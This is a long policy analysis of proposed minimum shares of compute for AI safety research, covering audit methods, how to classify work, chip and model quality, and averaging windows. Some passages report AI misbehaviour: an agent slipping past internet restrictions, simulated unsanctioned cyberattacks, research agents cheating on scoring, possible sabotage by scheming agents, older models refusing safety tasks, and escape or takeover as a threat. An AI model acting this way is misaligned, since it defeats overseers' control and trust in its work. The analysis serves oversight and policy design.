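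On September 9, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for independent assessments and for shared safety bars that determine when development should slow or stop. He wrote that a company should slow its capability growth if it couldn't otherwise meet a bar. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objects that a well-resourced lab already does everything on OpenAI's list, so the burden would fall on smaller companies. That is a fair criticism of duties to test, monitor and report, but it applies less to a safety bar, which would stop OpenAI from releasing any of its own models that fell short, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

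On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behavior. Altman had said earlier that month that OpenAI now writes safety cases before runs it expects to increase capability significantly, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*.

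OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes measures such as penalizing models that cheat in training, using partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox, and keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. A live monitor would pause a run automatically and alert a person. The guidelines also call for written dissents, approval by senior staff and a full account of the remaining risks. They do not cover the use of finished models.

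Most of these are actions rather than results. A regulator who copied the list into law would again be requiring effort, because a company could do everything on it and still have a model that escapes. thezvi thinks the full list would be far ahead of current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, comes closer to an outcome rule. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Each review must determine whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions, so no outsider has to accept the safety case.

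Anthropic and OpenAI disagree most about who would make the final decision. Anthropic would let the government stop a model. OpenAI has said that the international standards it wants would not automatically create licensing or mandatory review before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Altman and Brockman have since proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability level. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the first such test would focus on whether the company can still monitor its models, and that the proposal does not settle how the rules would be enforced.

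Congress is closer to Anthropic's position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release.

### Objections and replies

Companies will press assessors to lower their estimates, as the AI Futures Project expects. It also fears that a badly run system would crowd out rules that are harder to game. In the example above, the company only has to win over one pessimist to save a training run that may be worth billions of dollars. Using several assessors helps, as would paying them from the industry fund that Anthropic suggests, but assessors can only judge what they see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone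 can specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law alongside the policy it actually follows. The monthly ceiling depends on embedded evaluators having the full employee-like access that the labs promised, but he finds that the labs are not giving it, partly to protect trade secrets.

Two replies partly answer the worry, raised earlier, that a ceiling on near-term risk neglects long-run research. Companies can see stronger models coming and know they will need better methods to stay under the same ceiling, and assessors could look further ahead than a month. But companies can use each other's published methods for free, so each still has a reason to wait for the others to do the research. The AI Futures Project points to a similar gap with theft. If a company advances quickly with weak security,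 thieves can steal better technology from it, and a short-term assessment of the company may leave out that danger.

A hostile government could use risk estimates against an AI company. The worry is realistic, since the US government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In Florida, the attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until OpenAI had guardrails approved by a third party, and OpenAI replied that it was open to policies covering the whole industry. Using the same assessors and weights for every company would make it harder to single one out, and Amodei would allow officials to block a model only through clear procedures. But the government would still choose the assessors, and the AI Futures Project concedes that if they were biased, nobody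 could prove it. Compliance with a compute floor is easier to check.

Finally, regulators usually learn from failures. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and the authorities change the rules, but nobody would be able to do that after an AI takeover. The AI Futures Project would therefore require forecasts, and a safety case likewise has to persuade the reviewer before the run starts. Smaller incidents can still serve as warnings. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems and decided to train frontier models with no live internet access. Those changes did not prevent a second, milder failure in September, when an agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A forecast of takeover can't be checked against past takeovers, but a company that only has to meet an effort floor may be running a risk that nobody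 has tried to estimate.

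## What counts as safety work, and a share of what

The case for an effort floor depends on a share being easier for outsiders to check than an estimate of risk. Inspectors can already verify the amount and allocation of compute, or will be able to soon, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' science advisers. But Gan notes that while a cloud provider can see whether a job is training or inference, telling safety research from capability research is harder. An auditor checking a floor on research compute has to make both distinctions, first separating research from customer service to find the base, then separating safety work from other research.

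### The base

The large lab splits its compute evenly between research and customers, so a 20% floor requires 200 units of safety work a month if the base is research compute and 400 if it is all compute. Research compute is the more sensible base if the aim is to keep safety work in proportion to capability research, since a popular new product doesn't by itself create a need for more research into controlling future models. A base of all compute is harder to manipulate, because moving a job from the research column to the customer column leaves the total unchanged.

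A rule based on research compute still has to account for customer inference that also improves the next model, because the company trains on the conversations. In Dean and Larsen's plan for audited compute reports, the example company spends 21% of its compute answering customers, and about a tenth of that (2% of the total) feeds back into training. They count this 2% as capability compute. In the same proportion, the large lab would add about 95 units to its base, and the floor would rise from 200 units to 219. Timing is a bigger problem than the amount, because a company could store conversations in March and decide in September to train on them, after it had published its March figures. The AI Futures Project's proposed ban on training on customer data would avoid the problem, but companies would lose data that they value.

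Safeguard classifiers are models that check customers' requests and the AI's answers for misuse, such as attempts to get help with a weapon. They make AI safer, but the compute they need depends mainly on how much customers use the product. Dean and Larsen's example company spends 4% of its compute on classifiers, about a fifth of what it spends on answering customers. At that rate, the large lab's classifiers would use about 190 units. If these counted as safety research, the base would grow to 1,190 units and the floor to 238. The classifiers would cover 190 of those, so the lab would need only 48 units of other safety work instead of 200. Dean and Larsen put classifiers in a separate category from both research and customer service. This is better if the floor is meant to reserve compute for research, although a regulator might then want another rule to stop companies from running weaker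 classifiers to save chips.

Idle chips affect the safety total as well as the base. A company that reserves 200 units for its safety team but leaves half of them unused has done only 100 units of safety work.

Rented chips belong in a company's total, and cloud providers can help confirm how many it uses. Research that a company buys from others, such as generating training data, is harder to see, because the compute appears in the seller's records as serving a customer and doesn't appear in the buyer's records. Lifland would have auditors check that a company isn't using other developers' models for its own research, and that the models it sells aren't doing research outside the company that then comes back to it. Plenty of outside compute is available. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less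 than half of the world's AI chips.

A floor on agent labor needs a unit as well as a base. Suppose a lab assigns 20 of its 100 agents to safety. The safety agents mostly read logs and write short reports, so each uses half as many tokens as a capability agent and finishes twice as many tasks. Safety then has 20% of the agent-hours, 11% of the tokens and 33% of the tasks. Agent-hours are the steadiest measure, but an agent can accumulate hours while it waits for an experiment to finish. Tasks are closest to what a regulator cares about, but a company could split one task into ten.

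A standard list of tasks would make splitting harder. To measure how much of its research Claude does, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 pieces of model-development work into 542 categories of varying detail, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. A regulator could borrow the list but is unlikely to want a company's own model to decide which tasks count as safety work.

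### Safety work that also makes models stronger

Most safety research helps capability research to some degree. Human-feedback training, the best-known example, has people compare a model's answers and then trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to give dangerous or offensive answers, and it also did a great deal to make chatbots useful enough to sell. Robustness work, such as training a model to resist jailbreaks and handle unusual inputs, also makes the model more reliable for paying customers.

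Other kinds of work have less commercial value. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It can occasionally show why a model fails at a task, which helps developers fix the failure. Tests for dangerous abilities do little to make a model stronger, but companies also use the word "evaluations" for general tests of coding or reasoning, which routinely guide capability research. Monitoring a company's own agents adds almost nothing to what a model can do, but a company with good monitors may feel able to run more agents.

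Suppose the large lab claims 200 units of safety work, and an auditor considers three tests for what counts: any safety benefit, more benefit to safety than to capability, or minimal effect on capability. The sorting below is a rough judgment, and specialists would disagree about the middle rows.

| Work | Effect on capability | Any safety benefit | More safety than capability | Minimal effect on capability |
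|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the lab's own agents | Very small | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Very small | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Interpretability | Small | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Robustness | Moderate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Human-feedback training | Large | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total units | | 200 | 120 | 90 |
| Share of research compute | | 20% | 12% | 9% |

For the same work, the lab meets a 20% floor under the loosest test but has less than half of what it needs under the strictest. A company will also favor human-feedback training under a loose test, though it would have paid for that anyway, and may neglect robustness under a strict test that gives no credit for it.

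Anthropic seems to use something like the middle test for its own figures. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters) that the company counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Dean and Larsen are stricter, defining capability compute as anything with "any positive capabilities effects", including work that also helps safety, though in practice they count research with minimal capabilities effects as non-capability work.

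Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* why someone might prefer a strict definition. They want limits on capability compute to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel or reshape their work to avoid them, and they want reasonable experts to agree on how to classify most jobs. They think mistakenly treating harmless work as capability research does much less damage than missing work that speeds up progress. They don't much mind how the definition treats experiments that use very little compute.

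Westover and Sheffield point out that classifying everything an AI company does as capability work would satisfy all their conditions. They make exceptions for narrow safety activities and narrow product development, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety. They would consider removing one or both exceptions if these proved too hard to judge. That fallback could work for a cap on capability research but not for a safety floor, which has to count some work as safety.

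### How verified disclosure would work

Dean and Larsen published their plan for verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) on November 17, 2026. It has four steps.

1. Logging. The company keeps a database of all the GPU-hours it uses, a GPU-hour being an hour of work by one AI chip. Each entry records who ran the job, when, and on what type of chip. A research job's entry also includes its code and datasets. In the sample database, one researcher's job takes 96,000 GPU-hours and has a training script and a web dataset attached. Entries for customer inference record whether the output feeds into training, and entries for monitoring point to the work being monitored.
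2. Classification. The company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. It then uses AI and human reviewers to sort jobs into capability and non-capability work, and estimates how much compute was idle.
3. Disclosure. The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its chip-conversion ratios, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. The random sample of project descriptions goes in the same report.
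4. Audit. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The disclosure would start in the SB 53 safety framework and later move to financial filings or another channel with more liability. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about what the large lab pays for one unit of compute. Even before the move, Dean and Larsen expect the duty to report to prompt a lot of checking inside the company, because the chief executive and the board will want to be sure they aren't publishing something false.

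In the plan's worked example, a company divides its compute as follows.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers, with no effect on training | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results feeding into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The company's safety share depends on how a rule defines it, so an auditor could agree with every number in this table and still not know the share. The first definition below is closest to the one used so far.

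| Definition of the safety share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other research, as a share of research | 4 / 68 | 5.9% |
| The same, with customer traffic that feeds training added to the base | 4 / 70 | 5.7% |
| Other research and classifiers, as a share of research and classifiers | 8 / 72 | 11.1% |
| Other research, as a share of all compute | 4 / 100 | 4% |
| Other research and classifiers, as a share of all compute | 8 / 100 | 8% |

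Even 4% may be too high, because "other research" means research with little effect on capability, and some of it could be ordinary product development. A company reporting under a safety floor would need to split that category further.

The auditor has to look for hidden chips and also check that the compute it can see is allocated as the company claims. The second check is difficult for customers whose agreements prevent the company from keeping their data, because the log would contain no transcripts and the auditor would have to classify their traffic without reading it. The AI Futures Project thinks that with harsh enough penalties, interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify how much compute goes to customers, but it would still prefer auditors with extensive access inside the company.

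Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They based this estimate on reasoning about possible attacks on the system, not on a trial, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

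If the 6% error is a share of all compute, it matters much more for a floor than for a cap. A company under Dean and Larsen's 15% cap might actually be using 21% of its compute for capability research, which is still less than a third of the 64% in their example. But 6% of the large lab's compute is 120 units, so the lab could report 200 units of safety work, exactly what a 20% floor on its research requires, while doing only 80. The AI Futures Project suggests a starting floor of 5% of all compute, which is smaller than the possible error.

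### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle with classification because companies know much more about their own research than outsiders do, and because most research probably mixes safety with capability. It would instead have the auditor check that the company has published the work it did with its safety compute. A company would then have little reason to use that compute for capability research. For example, a training method that costs $10 million of compute to develop and gives a company a $30 million advantage over its rivals is worth developing in secret. If the company has to publish the method, its rivals get it free, and the company has spent $10 million without gaining an advantage.

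The incentive is imperfect, because a company may still find it worth paying for a method that cuts the cost of running a model even when everyone has it. Publication also spreads any capability gains from the work, including to companies abroad. For that reason, the AI Futures Project would have an American law require publication only of safety research, but would favor publishing all AI research under an international agreement. Publication doesn't ensure that the safety research is good.

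A more serious difficulty is that companies keep production code secret, so a stricter publication rule may make the research less relevant. The most useful safety experiments often use systems that a company is about to release or already uses for its own research. To find out whether a monitor would catch a misbehaving agent, for instance, researchers would ideally test it on the company's production agents. If they had to publish everything, the company would probably make them use an older or simplified system to avoid revealing its algorithms, and the monitor might work there but fail on the real one.

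As a compromise, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish all results and all code, with exceptions approved in advance for code that would, for example, reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the company published any capability progress. Redactions require some of the judgment that publication was meant to avoid, but the auditors would judge only the disputed parts, not every job in the database. The group wants the government to try a 5 to 20% safety minimum soon, largely because nobody has yet worked out the details of such rules.

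Some safety work shouldn't be public. When Anthropic gave METR's evaluators access to its internal systems in October 2026, it said that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A detailed test of how well a model can assist with a biological weapon is an obvious example. Publication therefore suits interpretability better than tests for dangerous abilities, which need either a long list of exceptions or a trusted reviewer.

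The AI Futures Project considers another option competitive with its own. Auditors would confirm that the company was using the compute for safety research and estimate how much it would gain from applying any capability insights to its best models. Regulators would then adjust the floor according to those gains. The company could keep its production code private, but the auditors would need enough expertise to judge the value of research that the company would have a strong incentive to play down.

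### What companies have disclosed

Anthropic published the most detailed figures so far in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on September 17, 2026. Soni reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety, as did 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI itself. The week ran from July 13 to July 20, according to IT之家. Anthropic would therefore meet a 10% floor on AI-led research but not on research as a whole. At 6% of research compute, the large lab would do 60 units of safety work, less than a third of what a 20% floor requires.

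Anthropic calls its figures conservative because of how it treated work that helped safety and capability equally. They are conservative compared with the loosest test, but the share could be lower still under Dean and Larsen's stricter definition, because some work that mostly helps safety also helps capability. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a compute share doesn't measure a company's whole safety effort. This is reasonable and helps explain why safety's share was higher for AI-led research, though Anthropic also benefits from the caveat because its own share looks small.

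Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute spending on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's calculations from the company's Form S-1. If the true shares are close to these limits, a safety floor of 20% of all compute would have taken about 36% of the compute left after serving paying customers in the first half of 2025, and about 27% in the first half of 2026. The floor would have become easier to meet relative to research only because Anthropic's other uses of compute grew faster than its service to paying customers.

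Combining the two documents gives a rough safety share for the whole company. At least 66% of compute spending went to training, research and internal use, and 6% of that is about 4% of the total. The estimate mixes six months of spending with one week of chip use, so it could easily be off by a percentage point or more. Anthropic runs all its workloads on one shared pool of compute, so an auditor can't check the split by counting the chips in a separate safety cluster.

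OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable split, so outsiders have to rely on estimates and on accounts such as the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2% for the Superalignment team.

| Company and period | Figure | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | About 6% | Safety's share of research compute | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, the same week | About 12% | Safety's share of compute for research carried out by AI | Anthropic |
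| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% | Paying customers' share of compute spending | Form S-1 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | Share of spending on training, research and internal use | Tom's Hardware, from the Form S-1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | Spending on inference, next to $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 10 to 15% | Share of the world's AI compute, for all uses | Epoch AI |

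The last row shows how many chips OpenAI had, which can help catch a company that reports too few, but it gives no information about safety. The 2024 estimate doesn't either, because it combines any safety research with the rest.

Independent evaluators may start checking such figures. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will monitor key metrics like those it has published. METR's team of six has company laptops and office space, and Anthropic's staff are allowed to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk, according to Infobae. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow, preset categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI's agreements with its assessors focus first on alignment and safeguards for models in training and internal use, according to the announcement that thezvi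 quotes.

METR does not have access to customer data or details of model architecture. An auditor of compute shares might need customer data to help check whether compute listed as customer service was really serving customers, and architecture details to help check whether a project listed as safety research had also produced a better design for the next model.

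## Meeting a floor with weaker models, older chips and low-priority compute

A company can record its chip-hours and label its jobs accurately and still give its safety researchers its worst resources. They might get the oldest chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did, according to Tech Brew, or computing time that nobody else wants, or an outdated model for their research. A company short of chips could end up doing this without meaning to evade anything, by putting its best equipment into the work it expects to lead to its next product.

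### Old chips

Suppose a lab gives safety 20% of its chip-hours, but on chips half as fast as the ones it uses for everything else. Out of every 100 chip-hours, safety's 20 are worth only 10 on a new chip, while capability research gets 80. Safety's share of effective compute, meaning chip time adjusted for speed, is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. If a is the share of chip-hours and q is the speed of safety's chips relative to the others, the formula is:

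effective share = aq / (aq + 1 − a)

To give safety a true 20% on the slower chips, the lab would have to assign it a third of all chip-hours.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one Nvidia GB200 chip, from the Blackwell generation, as equivalent to 2.53 H100s, from the older Hopper generation. It estimates that OpenAI had about 1.5 Hopper chips for each Blackwell chip at the end of 2025. A lab with that mix could meet a 20% floor on chip count using only Hopper chips, and safety work would then get about 12% of the lab's effective compute.

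To address this, Dean and Larsen propose counting H100-equivalents instead of hours. Epoch AI calculates these by comparing the number of 8-bit operations that each chip can theoretically perform, which makes Amazon's Trainium2 worth about 0.66 of an H100. But *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the same chips can do very different amounts of work depending on the software and networking around them. A safety team could receive its full quota of H100-equivalents on a badly connected cluster where large experiments run slowly. Timing a standard job on each cluster would reveal this, though the auditor would have to choose a job that resembles the team's work.

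A rule could avoid conversion ratios by applying the floor to each type of chip separately, so that safety work gets 20% of the GB200 hours and 20% of the H100 hours. This is easy to check, but it would make a safety team take new chips for work that runs well on old ones.

Giving safety older chips such as H100s still has a cost, because the company could use them to serve customers. The price of renting H100s on a one-year contract has risen 60% in the past year, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

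### Older models as research agents

A floor on agent labor has the same weakness, because an older model completes fewer research tasks with the same number of tokens. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, notes that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. A safety team that had to use the public model could therefore be working with a model a generation older than the one the capability teams use.

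Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) measures how much newer models improve on older ones. With each release, the company asks its model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. On the most open-ended tasks that staff gave Claude in coding sessions, its success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

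The last measure is of judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

The table assumes that safety work gets 20% of a lab's agent tokens and runs on the older model, that capability research gets the rest and runs on the newer one, and that useful work per token is proportional to the model's score.

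| Measure | Older score | Newer score | Safety's effective share of agent labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code (11 months apart) | 3 times | 52 times | 1.4% |
| Success on open-ended tasks (6 months apart) | 26% | 76% | 7.9% |
| Choosing a better next step (5 months apart) | 51% | 64% | 16.6% |

The proportionality assumption is crude, especially in the first row, since making code run 52 times as fast doesn't take 17 times as much research as making it run 3 times as fast. The middle row is probably the most useful because it covers whole tasks, but a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, and the mix of tasks changed over time. Anthropic chose the 129 moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so the percentages don't measure how the models compare with researchers in general.

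A regulator who wanted to weight tokens by model would have to choose among measures like these, and the answer could be anywhere from 1% to 17%. Requiring equal access would be simpler. Safety researchers would get every model that capability researchers use, on the same day and with the same token limits.

An auditor could check the first part from Dean and Larsen's logs of internal model use. In their invented sample, customers use m5 and m5-mini while the company's own agents run on m6-preview. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, verification technology could prove, for example, which model a company uses for internal research. A company might still give its safety team a weakened copy under the same name. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a LessWrong post about making labs sell access to their internal models, raises the same problem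 for outside users. To detect this inside a company, an auditor could send identical tasks through the safety team's account and a capability team's account and compare the results.

### Queues, interruptions and refused requests

Chip-hours are also less useful when they arrive late. Suppose an experiment takes six hours, and safety jobs wait 18 hours for chips while capability jobs start at once. An agent that needs each result before designing the next experiment gets one result a day on the safety team and four on the capability team. The safety team can still use its full quota by running four experiments in parallel, so its chip-hours can look normal despite the delay.

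If a training run saves its progress every four hours and the company takes the chips back every six, the interruptions waste a third of the run's logged time. On the half-speed chips from the first example, a 20% floor would then provide about 8% of effective compute. Off-peak hours are less wasteful. Overnight chips suit a long batch of tests, but they are no use for monitoring agents that work during the day.

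Checking an equal-priority rule would require more data than Dean and Larsen's log contains. The log lists the time window in which each job ran, but not when somebody requested it or how often the company interrupted it. With those fields, an auditor could compare waiting times and hours lost to interruptions for safety and capability jobs of similar size. The comparison would have to include chips reserved for particular teams, since a capability team with its own cluster never has to queue. The company could also reserve a cluster for safety, which is easy to verify, though some of its chips would sit idle whenever the team had no job ready.

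Reports of refused or delayed compute requests would reveal shortages that don't appear in totals, like the one Kahn's sources described at OpenAI. A useful report would list the size of each request, the decision, the reason and the delay. It would give the same figures for capability teams, because their requests are often refused too. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer, and less than two years later it cut the compute of one of his teams in favor of another project, Hindustan Times reports. He left for OpenAI shortly afterward.

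The numbers could still understate or overstate the team's needs. Staff who expect a refusal stop asking, so a short list may mean that the team has what it needs or that it has given up. A team that knows the list will be public may ask for more than it can use. Private interviews with the researchers would help an auditor interpret the list.

### Reasons to prefer an older model

A model good enough to do safety research may also be good enough to undermine it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a plan in which each generation of agents helps align the next. The plan could fail if a scheming agent, which secretly pursues its own aims, sabotages the research. An older model is less able to do this undetected, and testers have had longer to study it. A company that keeps its newest model away from the safety team may therefore be acting prudently.

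Some evidence suggests that newer models can behave worse. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. But those were cyberattacks, and the institute's tests of research sabotage haven't yet shown that older models behave better.

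*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues, April 2026) tested four Claude models as research agents inside a simulated AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety work. None did so unprompted. Mythos Preview and a preview of Claude Opus 4.7, the newest of the four, almost never refused a task. The earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found that the older Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused safety research tasks, so a team that had to use those models might get less done for reasons unrelated to the models' intelligence. The sabotage results are reassuring about current models, but the tests could only count sabotage that the testers recognized.

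Using an older model also doesn't solve the problem of honest mistakes, the main concern in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Much alignment research involves fuzzy questions whose answers are hard to check. Agents could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, and the company would wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. A weaker model probably makes more mistakes, though they may be easier to spot.

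### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project would apply this caution to capability research too. One of its options would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The group argues that this would delay when a model could sabotage research and align its successor to itself. It also argues that the public would probably get new models before companies used them internally, giving society more time to respond. The group adds that people who doubt AI research will accelerate have little reason to object, because the rule would slow companies most if research were accelerating rapidly.

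If the nine-month rule covered safety research, it would remove much of the access problem, because everyone would use the same old models and a 20% share of agent labor would really be about 20%. Exempting safety research would make a floor much more powerful. Using the success rates in the table, with safety agents on the new model and capability agents on one six months older, safety's 20% of tokens would do about 42% of the completed work:

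(0.2 × 76) / (0.2 × 76 + 0.8 × 26) = 42%

The exemption would also give companies a new reason to label capability research as safety research, since work with that label could use the best model. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to game. It also suggests a combined rule under which AI systems may do safety research only with compute whose results the company publishes.

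Auditors would have to judge whether what a model was doing counted as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible with practice. They would also need a definition of "finished training", because companies keep updating models after release. A company could gradually train an old model into a new one if updates didn't restart the nine months, but if every update did, it couldn't use even a small security fix for nine months.

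### Which safety tasks need the newest model

Safety research may need the newest model, either as the subject of study or as the researcher. Tests for dangerous abilities need it as the subject, because testing last year's model can't show what this year's can do. Monitors also have to work on the agents the company runs. A safety team without access to the newest model can't do either kind of work, however many chip-hours it has.

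In one study of fixing known problems, by contrast, small models and old chips were not much of a handicap, though the agents doing the research were strong. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery of users. The agents worked on small open models, and each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one H200, an older Hopper chip. The best methods for all ten problems also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size.

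*Position* (2025), which argues that labs should have to release small versions of their frontier models for outside research, likewise claims that safety findings transfer reliably between model sizes. If so, a lot of safety research could be done without the largest models, but a 4.7-fold difference in size is small compared with the gap between a small open model and a frontier one.

Chen and colleagues also had a slightly weaker model work on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the ECI, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores 158. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging for safety work by older models, but it doesn't show that a model nine months behind could do as well. The gap was only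 two ECI points, and the early version had already received some alignment-related training.

The experiments covered only failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that new failures at the frontier have no benchmarks, and that some may appear only when agents work for days, so studying them could take many long runs. That research needs the newest model and a lot of uninterrupted compute. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model, which could score higher by chance. More serious cheating could involve tampering with the scoring itself, which is a reason to let an older model do the routine work while researchers closely supervise the newest one.

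Because needs vary so much, a rule could give the safety team the right to use a proportional share of every type of chip and any internal model, without requiring it to use them. The team could then choose H100s for small experiments and an older model for sensitive work, and an auditor would only need to check that the team made these choices itself.

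## Averaging windows and the timing of effort

Good chips and models help a safety team less if they come too late. A percentage floor compares two totals, so the rule has to set an averaging window, the period over which an auditor adds them up. OpenAI's pledge did not clearly specify this window.

The window can't be a day, because labs use research compute unevenly. In a 2024 interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said that pretraining can take months and use tens of thousands of chips. Suppose the large lab, with 1,000 units of research compute a month, puts 90% of it into one training run for two months and gives the rest to safety. It would breach a daily 20% floor on about 60 consecutive days. Over a year, it could still meet the floor by giving safety 22% in the other ten months.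 If the window were a calendar quarter that contained the whole run, the lab would have to give safety 40% in the remaining month.

The lab could cut that 40% to 25% by starting the run a month before the quarter ends, so that half of it falls in each quarter. Short calendar windows therefore affect when companies train models. Long windows avoid this problem but allow a company to put off its safety work.

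### Postponing a year's safety work

Now suppose the large lab's research compute doubles every six months, the growth rate in Gan's scenario. The lab starts the year at 1,000 units a month, does no safety work until July, and then gives safety 30% of its compute.

| Quarter | Research compute | 20% of it | Safety work done | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,590 | 720 | 0 | 0% |
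| Second | 5,070 | 1,010 | 0 | 0% |
| Third | 7,170 | 1,430 | 2,150 | 30% |
| Fourth | 10,140 | 2,030 | 3,040 | 30% |
| Whole year | 25,970 | 5,190 | 5,190 | 20% |

The second half of the year holds two thirds of the lab's research compute, so using 30% of it for safety work meets an annual 20% floor exactly. The 1,730 units the lab skipped in the first half were 20% of that half's research compute, but making them up in the second half took only 10%. To do the whole year's safety work in the first half instead, the lab would have to use 60% of that half's research compute.

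The same lab breaches the floor twice under a quarterly window, and an auditor can see the first breach in April. It fails the first 13 tests of the year under a two-week window and passes the other 13. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing compute disclosures every two weeks, though they don't propose that interval as a test of compliance. The reporting interval can differ from the averaging window. If the lab published its share every two weeks under an annual floor, the public would see 13 reports of 0% while the lab was still within the law.

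A lab that waits too long can't catch up. If it did no safety work until October, it would need to give safety 51% of its research compute for the rest of the year. If it waited until December, giving safety all of that month's research compute would use only about 15% of the year's total. With frequent reports, the regulator would at least know in time.

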